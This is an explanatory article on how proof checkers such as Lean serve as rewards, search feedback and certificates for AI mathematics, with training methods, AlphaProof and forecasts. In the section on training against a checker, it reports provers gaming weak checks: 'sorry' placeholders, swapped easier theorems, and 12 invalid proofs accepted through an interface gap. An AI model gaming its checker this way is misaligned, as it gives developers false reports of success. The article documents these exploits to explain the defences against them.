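# Whether Formal Proof Checkers Such as Lean Could Drive Rapid AI Progress in Mathematics, and Why Automated Theorem Proving Lagged

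## What is a proof checker, and how could one speed up AI in mathematics?

A proof checker is a program that reads a mathematical proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. It is usually part of a proof assistant, the larger software in which people, and now AI models, write such proofs. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft. Lean is open source, and a nonprofit now develops it.

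Because a proof checker needs no human judge, many researchers expected AI to improve early and fast in mathematics, but for decades the programs disappointed them. That delay is now over. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists results ranging from minor open problems in January 2026 to the Riemann hypothesis in November. It is still an open question what part proof checkers played in ending the delay.

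### Informal and formal proofs

Journals and textbooks print informal proofs, which mix prose and formulas and rely on the reader to fill in what the author leaves out. For example, a textbook proof that the sum of two even numbers is even may consist only of the equation 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). The reader has to know what "even" means, see that a + b is a whole number, and remember the distributive law.

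A formal proof that the sum of two even numbers is even has to spell out every step. It starts from the definition that n is even if there is a whole number k with n = 2k. To show that 2a + 2b is even, it gives a + b as k and cites the distributive law by name. The mathematician Thomas Hales, in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), sets the standard at exhaustive checking, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do this by hand, but there are far too many steps, so a computer does it.

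Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. With a proof assistant, as van Doorn explains in *The internals of Lean* (2024), the user writes both the statement and the proof, and the program checks them. With an automated theorem prover, the user writes only the statement, and the program finds a proof or fails. Suppose a proof takes twenty steps and thirty moves look reasonable at each step. A checker reads twenty lines, while a program that searches blindly faces 30²⁰ possible sequences, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. Research mathematics is harder still, because a step may require a new definition or an intermediate result that isn't among the listed moves. A checker doesn't reduce the number of possibilities by itself, but it makes it easy to tell when a search has succeeded.

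### One theorem in Lean

Here is a complete Lean proof that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true.

```
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line states the theorem for any two propositions p and q. In it, h is the name of the assumption "p and q", and the claim, "q and p", comes after the last colon. The word "by" marks the start of the proof. Lean then displays a goal, which consists of what remains to be proved and the assumptions available. Here the goal is to prove q ∧ p from h.

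Each remaining line is a tactic, a command that closes the current goal or replaces it with simpler ones. And.intro is the rule that a proof of one proposition and a proof of another together prove both. Applying it backwards splits the goal in two, first q and then p. The right half of h is a proof of q, so the next line closes that goal, and the left half closes the other, leaving no goals. If the author had typed "h.left" instead of "h.right", Lean would have stopped there with an error, because h.left is a proof of p and the goal is q.

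Tactics are only instructions for building a proof. The object they build is a proof term, as the official textbook on Lean explains, and here the term is short enough to write out:

```
And.intro h.right h.left
```

Lean treats every proposition as a type and every proof of it as a term of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a term has the claimed type, much as an ordinary compiler rejects code that adds a number to a piece of text. A small program inside Lean, the kernel, does this. It checks that h.right proves q, that h.left proves p, and that And.intro combines them into a proof of q ∧ p. Because this matches the statement, the kernel accepts the theorem.

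Separating tactics from the kernel matters more for long proofs than for this one. Some tactics are complex programs that fill in hundreds of steps, and programs of that size have bugs. But a tactic cannot declare anything proved. It hands a term to the kernel to check, so according to the Lean reference manual, the worst a faulty tactic can cause is a confusing error message. *What is the kernel?*, a guide for people who want to write their own kernel, points out that Lean's is small enough for outsiders to do this and recheck exported proofs. The kernel could still have a bug, and the formal statement could still fail to say what the mathematician meant.

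Lean's users share a library called Mathlib. Later proofs can cite any theorem in it by name, so nobody has to prove basic facts such as the distributive law again. The library is growing quickly. In May 2026, de Moura reported about 270,000 theorems and 2.2 million lines of code in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). In October, Hales put it at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines from more than 700 contributors. Mathlib covers much of an undergraduate degree and a good deal of graduate mathematics, but it has gaps.

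Gaps in Mathlib seem to make it harder for AI systems to prove theorems. In *Eureka*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a language model try to prove 450 Lean statements from a graduate course's worth of material on random processes. It proved 111 of the 114 statements that used only definitions from Mathlib or a shared set of definitions. The other 336 concerned objects that Mathlib does not define, so each statement had to assume the properties it needed. The model proved 243 of these. Ganguly and colleagues suspect that the missing definitions explain most of the difference. That is plausible, though the topics missing from the library may also involve harder mathematics.

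### Rewards that a program can compute

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. A model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. When the score comes from a program that tests for correctness, researchers speak of a verifiable reward. *ReSyn* (2026) gives the usual set-up: for a question Q the model samples answers a₁ to a_G, a verifier V examines each one, and the reward is

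r_i = V(a_i),

which equals 1 if the verifier judges the answer correct and 0 otherwise.

The main alternative is a second model that has learned from human ratings to predict which answers people prefer. Its scores are approximations, so a model in training can find answers that score well without being good. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends using a program to judge answers wherever the task allows, since a fixed test takes almost no computation to run and flattery has no effect on it. The drawback, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, is that success may be rare. If a model fails at a theorem on every attempt, every reward is zero and training has no better attempt to favour.

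A proof checker is only one possible source of verifiable reward in mathematics. A far simpler program compares the model's final answer with a known one. This works for problems like "find the smallest n such that..." and needs no formal language, but it does not check the reasoning that led to the answer. It is therefore of little use for "prove that..." problems, which ask for the reasoning itself. A checker like Lean checks the whole argument, provided the model can write it in Lean. So when a developer reports that verifiable rewards made a model better at mathematics, the training may not have used Lean.

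### Training reward, search feedback and certificate

A proof checker can help an AI system in three ways. As a **training reward**, it scores the model's attempts, and the scores are used to update the model's weights. As **search feedback**, it guides a model whose weights are fixed. The model submits a partial proof, the checker returns errors and unfinished goals, and the model uses them in its next attempt. As a **certificate**, it confirms that a finished proof is correct, whatever the proof's source.

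Imagine a number theorist who wants a proof of some unproved statement T about prime numbers, and three different models that might supply it.

One model's developer has already trained it on a hundred thousand other statements in Lean, rewarding it for each proof the kernel accepted. The developer hopes this training will help the model prove T, for instance by teaching it to split a problem into useful lemmas sooner or abandon a hopeless approach earlier. The model might then write its proof of T in English without using Lean, since any benefit from the training is already in its weights.

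Another model has not been trained against a checker, but it can run Lean while it works on T. It proposes a lemma, writes it formally, and tries a proof. Lean returns one unproved goal, n ≠ 0. The assumptions don't imply this, so the model treats zero as a separate case in its next draft. The proof succeeds after four hundred such exchanges. The feedback during the search was decisive for T, but the model is no better at proving the next theorem than it was before.

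The last model never touches Lean. It reasons in English for some hours and produces twelve pages. A translation program turns these into Lean code and the kernel accepts the result. The checker contributed nothing to the discovery, but the number theorist can now rely on T without spending a month on the twelve pages. (Had the kernel rejected the code, and had somebody passed the errors back to the model for repair, the same check would have turned into search feedback. In practice the boundary can be this thin.)

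Real systems often combine these uses, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. The best-known case of Lean as a training reward is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which, together with a geometry program, reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. On Lean's website, Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind describes AlphaProof as a system based on reinforcement learning and says Lean's verification was key to its development. But AlphaProof also used Lean to search for its proofs at the contest, so we can't tell from its result how much the training alone contributed.

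Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, ran some on a related task, proving that computer programs meet their specifications. Training a model with rewards from the checker of Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, raised its success rate on the cleaned-up set of tasks from 9.7% to 31.1%. In separate work with Lean, Tan left the model's weights unchanged and improved how it used the checker, by breaking each proof into smaller goals and repairing the pieces. This raised the success rate on a small pilot set from 46.2% to 69.2%. The sizes of the two gains aren't comparable because the tasks and languages differ, but the results show that each method can work without the other.

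Ganguly and colleagues offer a more dramatic case of search feedback. Their service, Eureka, runs an openly available model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with no extra training for the task. In their illustration, which uses the goal q ∧ p from the example above, the model tries several tactics on a copy of the proof held in memory, drops those that fail, and writes the branch that works into the file. Eureka proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of Lean statements from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, at an average cost of $0.17 each. The first run solved 85.7% of the problems, and restarts from saved work supplied the remaining proofs. Before Eureka returns a proof, a separate program certifies it by confirming that the theorem's statement is unchanged, looking for gaps and unauthorised axioms, and running the kernel once more.

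The score of 670 shows what a current model can do with Lean, but it does not separate the value of Lean's feedback from the model's existing ability. Although the model had no extra training, DeepSeek's developers may have used formal proofs when they originally built it.

Certificates are the easiest of the three to over-interpret because they are the most visible. Liu recounts that in January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a different system, Aristotle from the company Harmonic, translated them into Lean. Lean's approval is good evidence that those proofs are right, but no evidence that GPT-5.2 Pro learned to find them by practising in Lean. The reverse mistake is also possible, since a proof in plain English may come from a model that trained against a checker for months. To measure the effect of a training reward,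 a developer has to compare models trained with and without it. Measuring the effect of search feedback requires taking Lean away while the model works and seeing how many proofs it still finds.

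## Why was mathematics expected to be an early place for fast AI progress?

Years before anyone could make such comparisons, researchers had an argument that proof checkers would make mathematics one of the first fields where AI improved quickly. It goes roughly like this:

1. Checking is cheap and exact. A computer can tell whether a formal proof is correct, usually within minutes, and nobody has to pay an expert to read it.
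2. Attempts are unlimited. A chemist has to run the reaction and wait, but a program looking for proofs needs only computing time.
3. A system can learn from its own successes. Every proof the checker accepts is a correct example to train on, even if no human has ever written a formal proof of that theorem.
4. Skill should therefore compound. Training on those proofs makes the system better, the better system proves harder theorems, and their proofs become training data for the next round.

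The usual precedent for the last step is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi without studying human games. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses this output to look ahead. The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to imitate the search and to predict the winners of finished games, which makes the next search stronger. Researchers hoped that in mathematics, a proof accepted by the checker could serve the same purpose in training as a won game.

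### Who made the argument

In 2019 Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research and others launched the *IMO Grand Challenge* to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In this yearly contest, school students get nine hours over two days to solve six problems worth seven points each. To avoid disputes about marking, the founders proposed giving the AI each problem in Lean and requiring a formal proof that Lean's kernel could check within ten minutes. Selsam told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that he considered the contest's problems the hardest kind that smart people can learn to solve fairly reliably.

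Christian Szegedy, then at Google, predicted in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (Szegedy, 2019) that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning within the next decade, and that the best chance of getting there was to build a superhuman mathematician first. He noted that AlphaZero had needed only a few days to rediscover what human players had taken centuries to learn. He also explained in the draft, later published as Szegedy (2020), that a checker would not be enough, because a system needs theorems to practise on and people had formalized only a tiny part of mathematics. He therefore wanted programs to translate textbooks and papers into a formal language, which is called autoformalization. He expected reasoning and translation to improve each other, since a better reasoner can fill larger gaps in a written argument, and a better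 translator supplies more statements to reason about.

By late 2024 language models were good at school mathematics, and debate had turned to what would stop them going further. In *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) saw two obstacles. The first was a shortage of training material, because advanced mathematics offers few worked solutions to imitate. The second was the difficulty of marking a model's work. Almost every problem in the AIME, an American high-school contest, has a number as its answer, whereas the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, all call for proofs. Language models were notorious for writing proof steps that looked right but were wrong. A proof checker helps with both obstacles, because it marks proofs and lets a model produce its own training examples. Yang and colleagues called formal reasoning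 indispensable for the next level of AI in mathematics, though they expected it to work alongside reasoning in ordinary language.

Adam Marblestone, who sits on the board of the nonprofit that develops Lean, gave a similar reason in Asterisk in 2025. He borrowed a diagram from David Pfau of DeepMind that shows only a few ways for machine learning to grow. A program can play against itself, but only in closed worlds like Go, where the rules decide who has won. It can also imitate huge amounts of human writing, where no rule settles what is correct. Mathematics is the exception because a program can use both methods there.

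### How far the comparison with Go holds

Of the four steps, the best supported is that proofs can be checked exactly and with little computation. But a system learns less from a checker's verdict than from the result of a game. Almost every game of Go has a winner, so even a game between two beginners shows something about which positions lead to a win. A failed proof attempt might have been one line from the end or hopeless from the start, and the checker's rejection doesn't distinguish the two. Szegedy listed this among the main differences between mathematics and games.

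Unlimited attempts also help less when the number of possible moves is unlimited. A Go player never has more than 361 places to put a stone, but a single Lean tactic can contain any expression the author writes. Take the theorem that for every n there are n consecutive whole numbers, none of them prime. The standard proof starts the run at (n + 1)! + 2, where (n + 1)! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n + 1. The first number in the run is divisible by 2, the next by 3, and so on up to n + 1. The proof is routine once somebody has written down (n + 1)! + 2, but the prover has to come up with that expression because it isn't on any list of legal moves.

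Language models offer a way around the infinite choice of moves, since they write their next step as text instead of choosing it from a list. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, an OpenAI study, and regarded the infinite choice as a problem that earlier work had begun to address. Language models only partly solve it because, as Yang and colleagues note, no amount of search will find a proof if the model never proposes a crucial step.

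Polu and colleagues were more concerned about the lack of an opponent. When AlphaZero plays against itself, its opponent is exactly as good as it is, so the games never stay much too hard or too easy for long. A theorem doesn't get easier when the prover is weak. Suppose a system has an even chance of proving a statement on each attempt. After ten attempts, it has a 99.9% chance of at least one success to learn from. If its chance on each attempt is one in a million, it has only about a 0.1% chance of any success after a thousand attempts. Self-play automatically keeps a Go program's odds near even, but in mathematics somebody has to find problems of the right difficulty.

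Bolotnikov (2021), in *Reinforcement learning for ATP*, suggested on the Lean community's forum that a program could invent its own theorems, with one component generating harder and harder ones while another learned to prove them. Zygimantas Straznickas, who was trying to build something similar, replied that a large random logic puzzle can be harder than any open problem in mathematics and still be of no interest, so the two components might just get better at such puzzles. Scott Morrison worried about problems that are easy to create but very hard to solve, such as factoring the product of two enormous primes. Others proposed rewarding short statements, or statements that resemble known theorems. Nobody had a tested solution, and Straznickas knew two experienced researchers who had tried reinforcement learning on theorem proving and quickly given up. Selsam, who also took part, thought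 people should write many of the most important tricks themselves, because these were easy for a person to program and almost impossible for a machine to discover.

Polu and colleagues gave their model collections of statements of varied difficulty, without proofs, and it progressed from the easier ones to the harder ones. Szegedy had a more ambitious plan to get problems by translating the existing literature, which would also have kept the system working on mathematics that people care about. Both approaches give up part of what made AlphaZero so impressive, because the program again depends on humans for its problems, if not for its proofs.

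The breadth of mathematics is also an obstacle. Strong Go players all learn much the same things because they have to be ready for any opponent, whereas a specialist in number theory may know little geometry. The OpenAI model's results fit this. One round of training on its own proofs, and on estimates of how far each goal was from being proved, raised its success rate on unseen theorems from Lean's library from 46.7% to 56.3%, but on competition problems only from 28.4% to 28.5%. After further rounds, the improvement began to carry over to competition problems.

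The hope for fast progress rested on compounding, but the early evidence for it was discouraging. Over eight more rounds of expert iteration, in which a model proves theorems and then trains on the results, the model's success rate on library theorems rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. Polu and colleagues found that the gains followed a logarithmic curve. Their figures work out to about two percentage points for every doubling of the number of rounds, so each improvement took longer than the one before. A success rate has to level off as it nears 100%, but 62.6% is well short of that. Training on successful proofs still helped, and it beat spending the same computing power on search alone. Almost three years later, Yang and colleagues still described gains that faded after a few rounds, and they called continuous improvement from a checker's feedback an open problem.

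The alignment researcher Jacob Hilton defended the argument in 2025 in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, treating these as ordinary engineering difficulties. He agreed that finding good moves and good problems is often a bottleneck, but thought such bottlenecks were easier to overcome than the lack of an automatic score that takes little compute. In board games and video games, where such a score exists, a fairly small research effort had been enough to produce superhuman play. This is a reasonable argument that AI would succeed in mathematics, but it doesn't show when.

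### Forecasts of an Olympiad gold

Some people gave dates or probabilities. In September 2020, Quanta Magazine suggested that that year's Olympiad might be the last without an AI competitor. This was too early, as Google DeepMind (2024) did not announce a medal-level score until July 2024, when AlphaProof and its geometry partner reached the silver level.

Most forecasters instead underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, discussed the question in November 2021. Christiano set out the terms of a bet a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold under contest time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano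 treated as 16%. They agreed to settle the bet in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. A gold would earn Yudkowsky log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit, and no gold would earn Christiano log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano said beforehand that losing might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google solved the same five of the six IMO problems, just enough for gold, as Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) recounts. A prediction market on the bet resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. Yudkowsky won the bet, but he too had thought gold unlikely. One event can't prove either forecast wrong, since things with a 16% chance happen about one time in six.

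Christiano's reasoning held up better than his 8% forecast for gold. He had put only 4% on an AI solving the contest's hardest problem, and in 2025 both models failed on problem six. He had also warned that gold was a noisy target, because AI would have four contests to try and one might happen to suit it. Epoch AI similarly concluded that the five problems solved in 2025 were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved before.

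Other forecasts were further off. In February 2022, the community estimate for an AI gold on the forecasting site Metaculus was December 2032, and a differently weighted estimate was April 2035, according to *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*. These dates were more than seven and almost ten years too late. Even after the silver medal, prediction markets put the chance of a gold by the end of 2025 at under 20%, though on slightly stricter criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*. Marblestone came much closer in early 2025, when he expected a win in one to three years, but the gold took only about half a year.

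Many people who expected an AI to win Olympiad gold were wrong about how it would happen. In the comments on Christiano's post, a former Olympiad silver medallist described how a collection of specialised solvers might do it. Some programs could solve the geometry problems through lengthy algebra, others could solve certain equations, and together they might score 35 out of 42 points in an easy year like 2015. OpenAI's model also scored 35, but it was a general reasoning model that wrote its proofs in English, without tools.

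The mathematician Terence Tao had thought this kind of training impractical. The Decoder reports that in June 2025 he said Olympiad problems were still too hard for AI under contest conditions, and that "you can't hire enough humans to grade those". By this argument, a model can't practise on enough proofs in English because human marking is expensive, so progress should depend on a proof checker. Yang and colleagues had raised the same difficulty about marking. But OpenAI's team said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that it had used general reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, rather than formal verification tools. So a proof checker wasn't the only way to get a good enough training signal.

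Harmonic's Aristotle, which uses the formal proof checker Lean, also scored at gold level that July, according to a magazine article that nymnympseudonym reposted on a forum in 2026. The founders of the Grand Challenge had therefore chosen a workable format, but they and many others had not foreseen that a model could do as well without it.

### Forecasts about research mathematics

In the same article, from early 2026, Szegedy predicted that AI would reach "superhuman intelligence" in mathematics that year, meaning it would solve problems that humans can't. The article added that this hadn't happened yet. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* lists an OpenAI model's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture that May, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture from Anthropic's Claude Fable in July, and ten more open problems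 that OpenAI announced soon afterwards. Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* adds the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Many people had tried to solve these problems for decades, so by any ordinary reading Szegedy got the year right, even if humans might have solved them eventually. Some mathematicians were slower to say so. In July, Fortune (2026) reported Kevin Buzzard's view that the Jacobian result showed the potential of language models to *eventually* become the "supermathematician" Szegedy had described.

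In 2019 Szegedy expected autoformalization to come first and superhuman problem-solving to emerge soon after. But the Erdős proofs of January 2026 show that a model could find a proof in English before a different system translated it into Lean. He was right, though, that a system should learn from the mathematics humans have written, in the language they wrote it in. The alternative, a program that explores outward from the axioms by itself as AlphaZero explored Go, would have been closer to the original analogy.

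Even forecasts from the start of 2026 were often too slow. February slides from the Topos Institute (2026) appear to place the "Millennium prize age" of AI mathematics in 2027 or 2028. Liu's dates for the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems, put the start of that age in November 2026. In January the blogger behind Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, and by the summer considered the forecast all but lost, though it was somewhat unclear what should count. A scenario from February 2025, quoted by a reader under Hilton's essay, did better on timing. In it, Google DeepMind produces the first AI solution to a Millennium problem in 2025 or 2026, using a huge search through proof trees and some tricks specific to the field.

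*Forward looking*, a blog post from early 2026, predicts that by the end of the year AI systems will be better than the median professional mathematician at both writing and checking research-level proofs in ordinary language. It explicitly excludes formal work in systems like Lean. The year's results bear out the prediction about writing proofs. They are much weaker evidence about checking, because producing a correct new proof doesn't show how many errors a model would miss in someone else's.

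Hilton himself forecast that AI would become "vastly superhuman" at mathematics between 2029 and 2033. By this he meant that within a couple of hours, the AI should produce a formal proof or disproof of anything a human mathematician could have settled informally in ten years. A list of solved problems can't show that an AI meets that standard, because it leaves out the failures.

Hilton also thought that formal translation had played little part in AI's mathematical ability up to 2025, but that it would matter more later. A superhuman system, he reasoned, has to train on solutions harder than any a human could produce, and he doubted that purely informal checking could be reliable enough for this. One reader disagreed, arguing that human mathematicians have become steadily better at proving things while checking each other's work in ordinary prose. On this view, AI models might also keep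 improving, even past the human level, without a proof checker if they became good enough at finding mistakes.

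## How is a model trained against a proof checker?

Training against a proof checker is a loop that computers run for days or weeks. One pass through it looks like this:

1. Take a formal statement from a large collection of theorems without proofs.
2. Have the model attempt a proof several times, say 32. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. Run Lean on every attempt.
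4. Give a reward of 1 to each attempt that Lean accepts and 0 to the rest.
5. Adjust the model's weights so that attempts like the accepted ones become more likely, then go back to step 1.

A model that has never seen Lean would fail at step 2 almost every time, so developers first train it on existing proofs. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained a model on 10 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of text about mathematics and code, and then on 258,000 single proof steps from Mathlib, before starting the loop.

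The reward in step 4 is only as reliable as the test behind it. A model could exploit a weak test by using Lean's placeholder "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof and causes a warning instead of an error, or by replacing the theorem with an easier one. In evaluating its open provers, *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counted an attempt as correct only if it compiled without errors, contained no "sorry", and repeated the target statement word for word. Kripner and Straka's prover exploited a less obvious gap, finding 12 invalid proofs that were accepted because the interface it used to try single tactics did not send the results to the kernel. Kripner and Straka now check each new piece of a proof as the prover adds it, and recheck every finished proof as an ordinary Lean file.

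Lean also takes time to check each attempt, so a developer has to set a time limit. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) compared limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. Five seconds gave the worst model, because even fairly simple proofs timed out and earned no reward. But 30 seconds was sometimes worse than 10 or 15. Kim and Yun suggest that a tighter limit discards long, complicated proofs and so teaches the model to write short ones.

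### Expert iteration and policy gradients

There are two common ways to carry out step 5. The simpler one is expert iteration, which Polu and colleagues used in the OpenAI study. The developer keeps only the accepted proofs and trains the model to imitate them, as if people had written them. The improved model then tries the theorems again. Polu and colleagues' model had 774 million weights and learned from single proof steps. It took a goal and the theorem's name as input and produced the next tactic. They included the name because it hints at where in Mathlib the theorem belongs, and so at which earlier results might help.

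Proving and training can also run at the same time instead of in separate rounds. According to slides for a Harvard course, a 2022 system called HyperTree Proof Search did this and updated the model's weights continuously.

The other way is a policy-gradient method, which also learns from the failures. ("Policy" is the technical name for the rule by which a model picks its next output.) For a group of attempts y₁ to y_G at the same theorem, the basic update moves the weights in the direction

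Σ A_i ∇ log π(y_i).

Here π(y_i) is the probability that the model writes attempt y_i, and ∇ log π(y_i) is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. A_i is the attempt's advantage, and the update makes the attempt more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. Expert iteration fits the same formula with an advantage of 1 for every accepted proof and 0 for every rejected one.

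Both Leang and colleagues and Kim and Yun used a policy-gradient method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It computes the advantage by comparing each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose that one attempt out of 32 succeeds. The mean reward is 1/32, or about 0.031, and the standard deviation is √(0.031 × 0.969), or about 0.174. The successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.031)/0.174 ≈ 5.57, and each failure gets (0 − 0.031)/0.174 ≈ −0.18. The same calculation for other groups gives these values:

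| Successes out of 32 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 5.57 | −0.18 |
| 8 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 16 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 31 | 0.18 | −5.57 |
| 32 | 0 | – |

The only successful proof of a hard theorem therefore counts 31 times as much as each of the 31 successful proofs of an easy theorem. Plain expert iteration would weight all these proofs equally.

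The full method adds two restraints. The first limits how much a single update can gain by changing the probability of any attempt, so that one lucky proof doesn't distort the model. The second penalizes the model for drifting too far from its starting point. Leang and colleagues dropped this penalty to encourage the model to explore more.

The first row of the table is the problem of rare success again: if all 32 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. (The last row has the same defect, but it's a happier one.) If the model proves a theorem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

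1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a success probability of p = 0.001, about 3% of groups of k = 32 attempts would contain a success, and the rest would be wasted. The developer would need 693 attempts at the theorem for an even chance of at least one success.

More attempts help, but choosing theorems that the model can sometimes prove takes less compute. Leang and colleagues made eight attempts at each problem and kept it only if between one and five succeeded. Filtering this way requires a large stock of formal problems at many levels of difficulty, which for years nobody had.

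### Rewards for single tactics

Another weakness of GRPO is that it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a proof has forty sound tactics followed by one bad one, the update discourages all 41 equally. Lean reports where the first error is as well as whether it accepts the proof, and Kim and Yun used the error's location to reward individual tactics.

In Kim and Yun's scheme, every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1. In a rejected proof, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05, and the tactic with the error and everything after it score −0.1. The later tactics get the lower score even if Lean reports no error in them, because the model based them on a step that doesn't work. Kim and Yun subtract the group's mean reward from these scores and add the result to the ordinary advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic. That token is usually the tactic's name,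 such as "apply", and it largely determines what comes next. Spreading the score over the whole tactic, or putting it at the end, worked less well.

Under these formulas, the model can still learn from a group with no successes. The ordinary advantages are all zero, but the model still gets a penalty of 0.1 for tactics from the error onwards and 0.05 for those before it. It can learn from this which tactics Lean rejects, though not which ones lead to a proof.

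Kim and Yun tested the method on the 244 test problems in MiniF2F, a standard collection of school competition problems in Lean. They counted a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded, a measure called "pass@64". The starting model, STP-Lean, scored 56.7%. Training with whole-proof rewards alone added 1.2 percentage points, and adding the tactic rewards brought the total gain to 2.5 points. The difference between the two methods is about three problems. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, neither method improved on the starting model's 19.1% with 64 attempts, although the tactic rewards helped slightly with 32 attempts.

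Tactic rewards alone barely improved the MiniF2F score, which was 56.8%. A model can earn them for valid steps that don't lead to a proof, so it still needs the reward for finishing. Kim and Yun trained on only 10,000 examples, and their models wrote Lean directly without reasoning in English first, so the gain might be larger or smaller in a bigger system. So far, the method looks like a modest improvement that takes almost no extra work, since Lean produces the error messages anyway.

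### One tactic at a time, or the whole proof at once

A prover that writes one tactic at a time can use Lean's response before it chooses the next. In the earlier theorem that "p and q" implies "q and p", the assumption h is p ∧ q and the goal is q ∧ p. The model might propose two tactics, "exact h" and "apply And.intro", and Lean runs both. The first fails because h has the two halves in the wrong order, so the prover discards it. The second works and leaves two goals, q and p, and the model then proposes tactics for those.

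Repeating this produces what researchers call an AND-OR tree, which branches in two ways. When the model proposes several tactics for one goal, only one has to succeed, but when a tactic leaves several goals, the prover must prove them all. The tree lets the prover work on the goals separately and spend more time on the harder ones. In a proof by induction, for example, the base case may take one tactic and the inductive step fifty.

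The tree grows far too quickly to explore completely. AlphaProof and NanoProof therefore use a version of AlphaZero's search, which repeats three operations:

1. Starting at the theorem, follow the most promising branches down to a goal that the search has not yet explored.
2. Have the network propose tactics for that goal, run them in Lean, and add the valid ones to the tree.
3. Estimate how far the new goals are from a proof, and use the estimate to revise the values of the branches above them.

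The estimate in the third operation comes from a part of the network called the critic. In NanoProof, the reward for a finished proof is −d, where d is the number of tactics along the longest branch of its tree. The critic learns to predict this number for whatever remains to be proved. The proof of q ∧ p contains three tactics, but its longest branch has two, so its reward is −2. This reward encourages the prover to split a theorem into independent parts and to keep each part short.

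The alternative is to have the model write the whole proof before Lean checks it. The model then has to work out which goals remain after each tactic without Lean's help, and a mistake in line 3 can spoil two hundred later lines. But a developer can use an ordinary language model without building a search system, and the model can reason in English before it writes any Lean. Most of the best-known open provers since 2025 work this way.

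Some systems fall in between, such as BFS-Prover-V2, which writes one tactic at a time but doesn't split a proof into separate goals. Kripner and Straka list its score on MiniF2F as 86.1%, or 95.1% when a general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, plans the proof. They consider it an open question whether tree search with a small model can compete with a large language model when both get the same amount of computing.

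### AlphaProof

AlphaProof is the largest documented attempt to do for mathematics what AlphaZero did for Go. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described the method in *Nature* more than a year after Google DeepMind announced the Olympiad result. The method starts with a pre-trained language model and improves it using the AlphaZero procedure.

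AlphaProof first needed problems to train on. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, explain that a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from English into some 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but this did less harm than one might expect because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement. AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it could learn even from false ones.

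A central program then handed out the statements, favouring those that AlphaProof had not yet solved or had solved only some of the time. It allowed a longer search for statements that AlphaProof had repeatedly failed to solve. Lean checked the results, and the successful proofs and disproofs became training data for the network. This resembles expert iteration, with the search as the expert, because the network learns to find directly what it could previously find only by searching.

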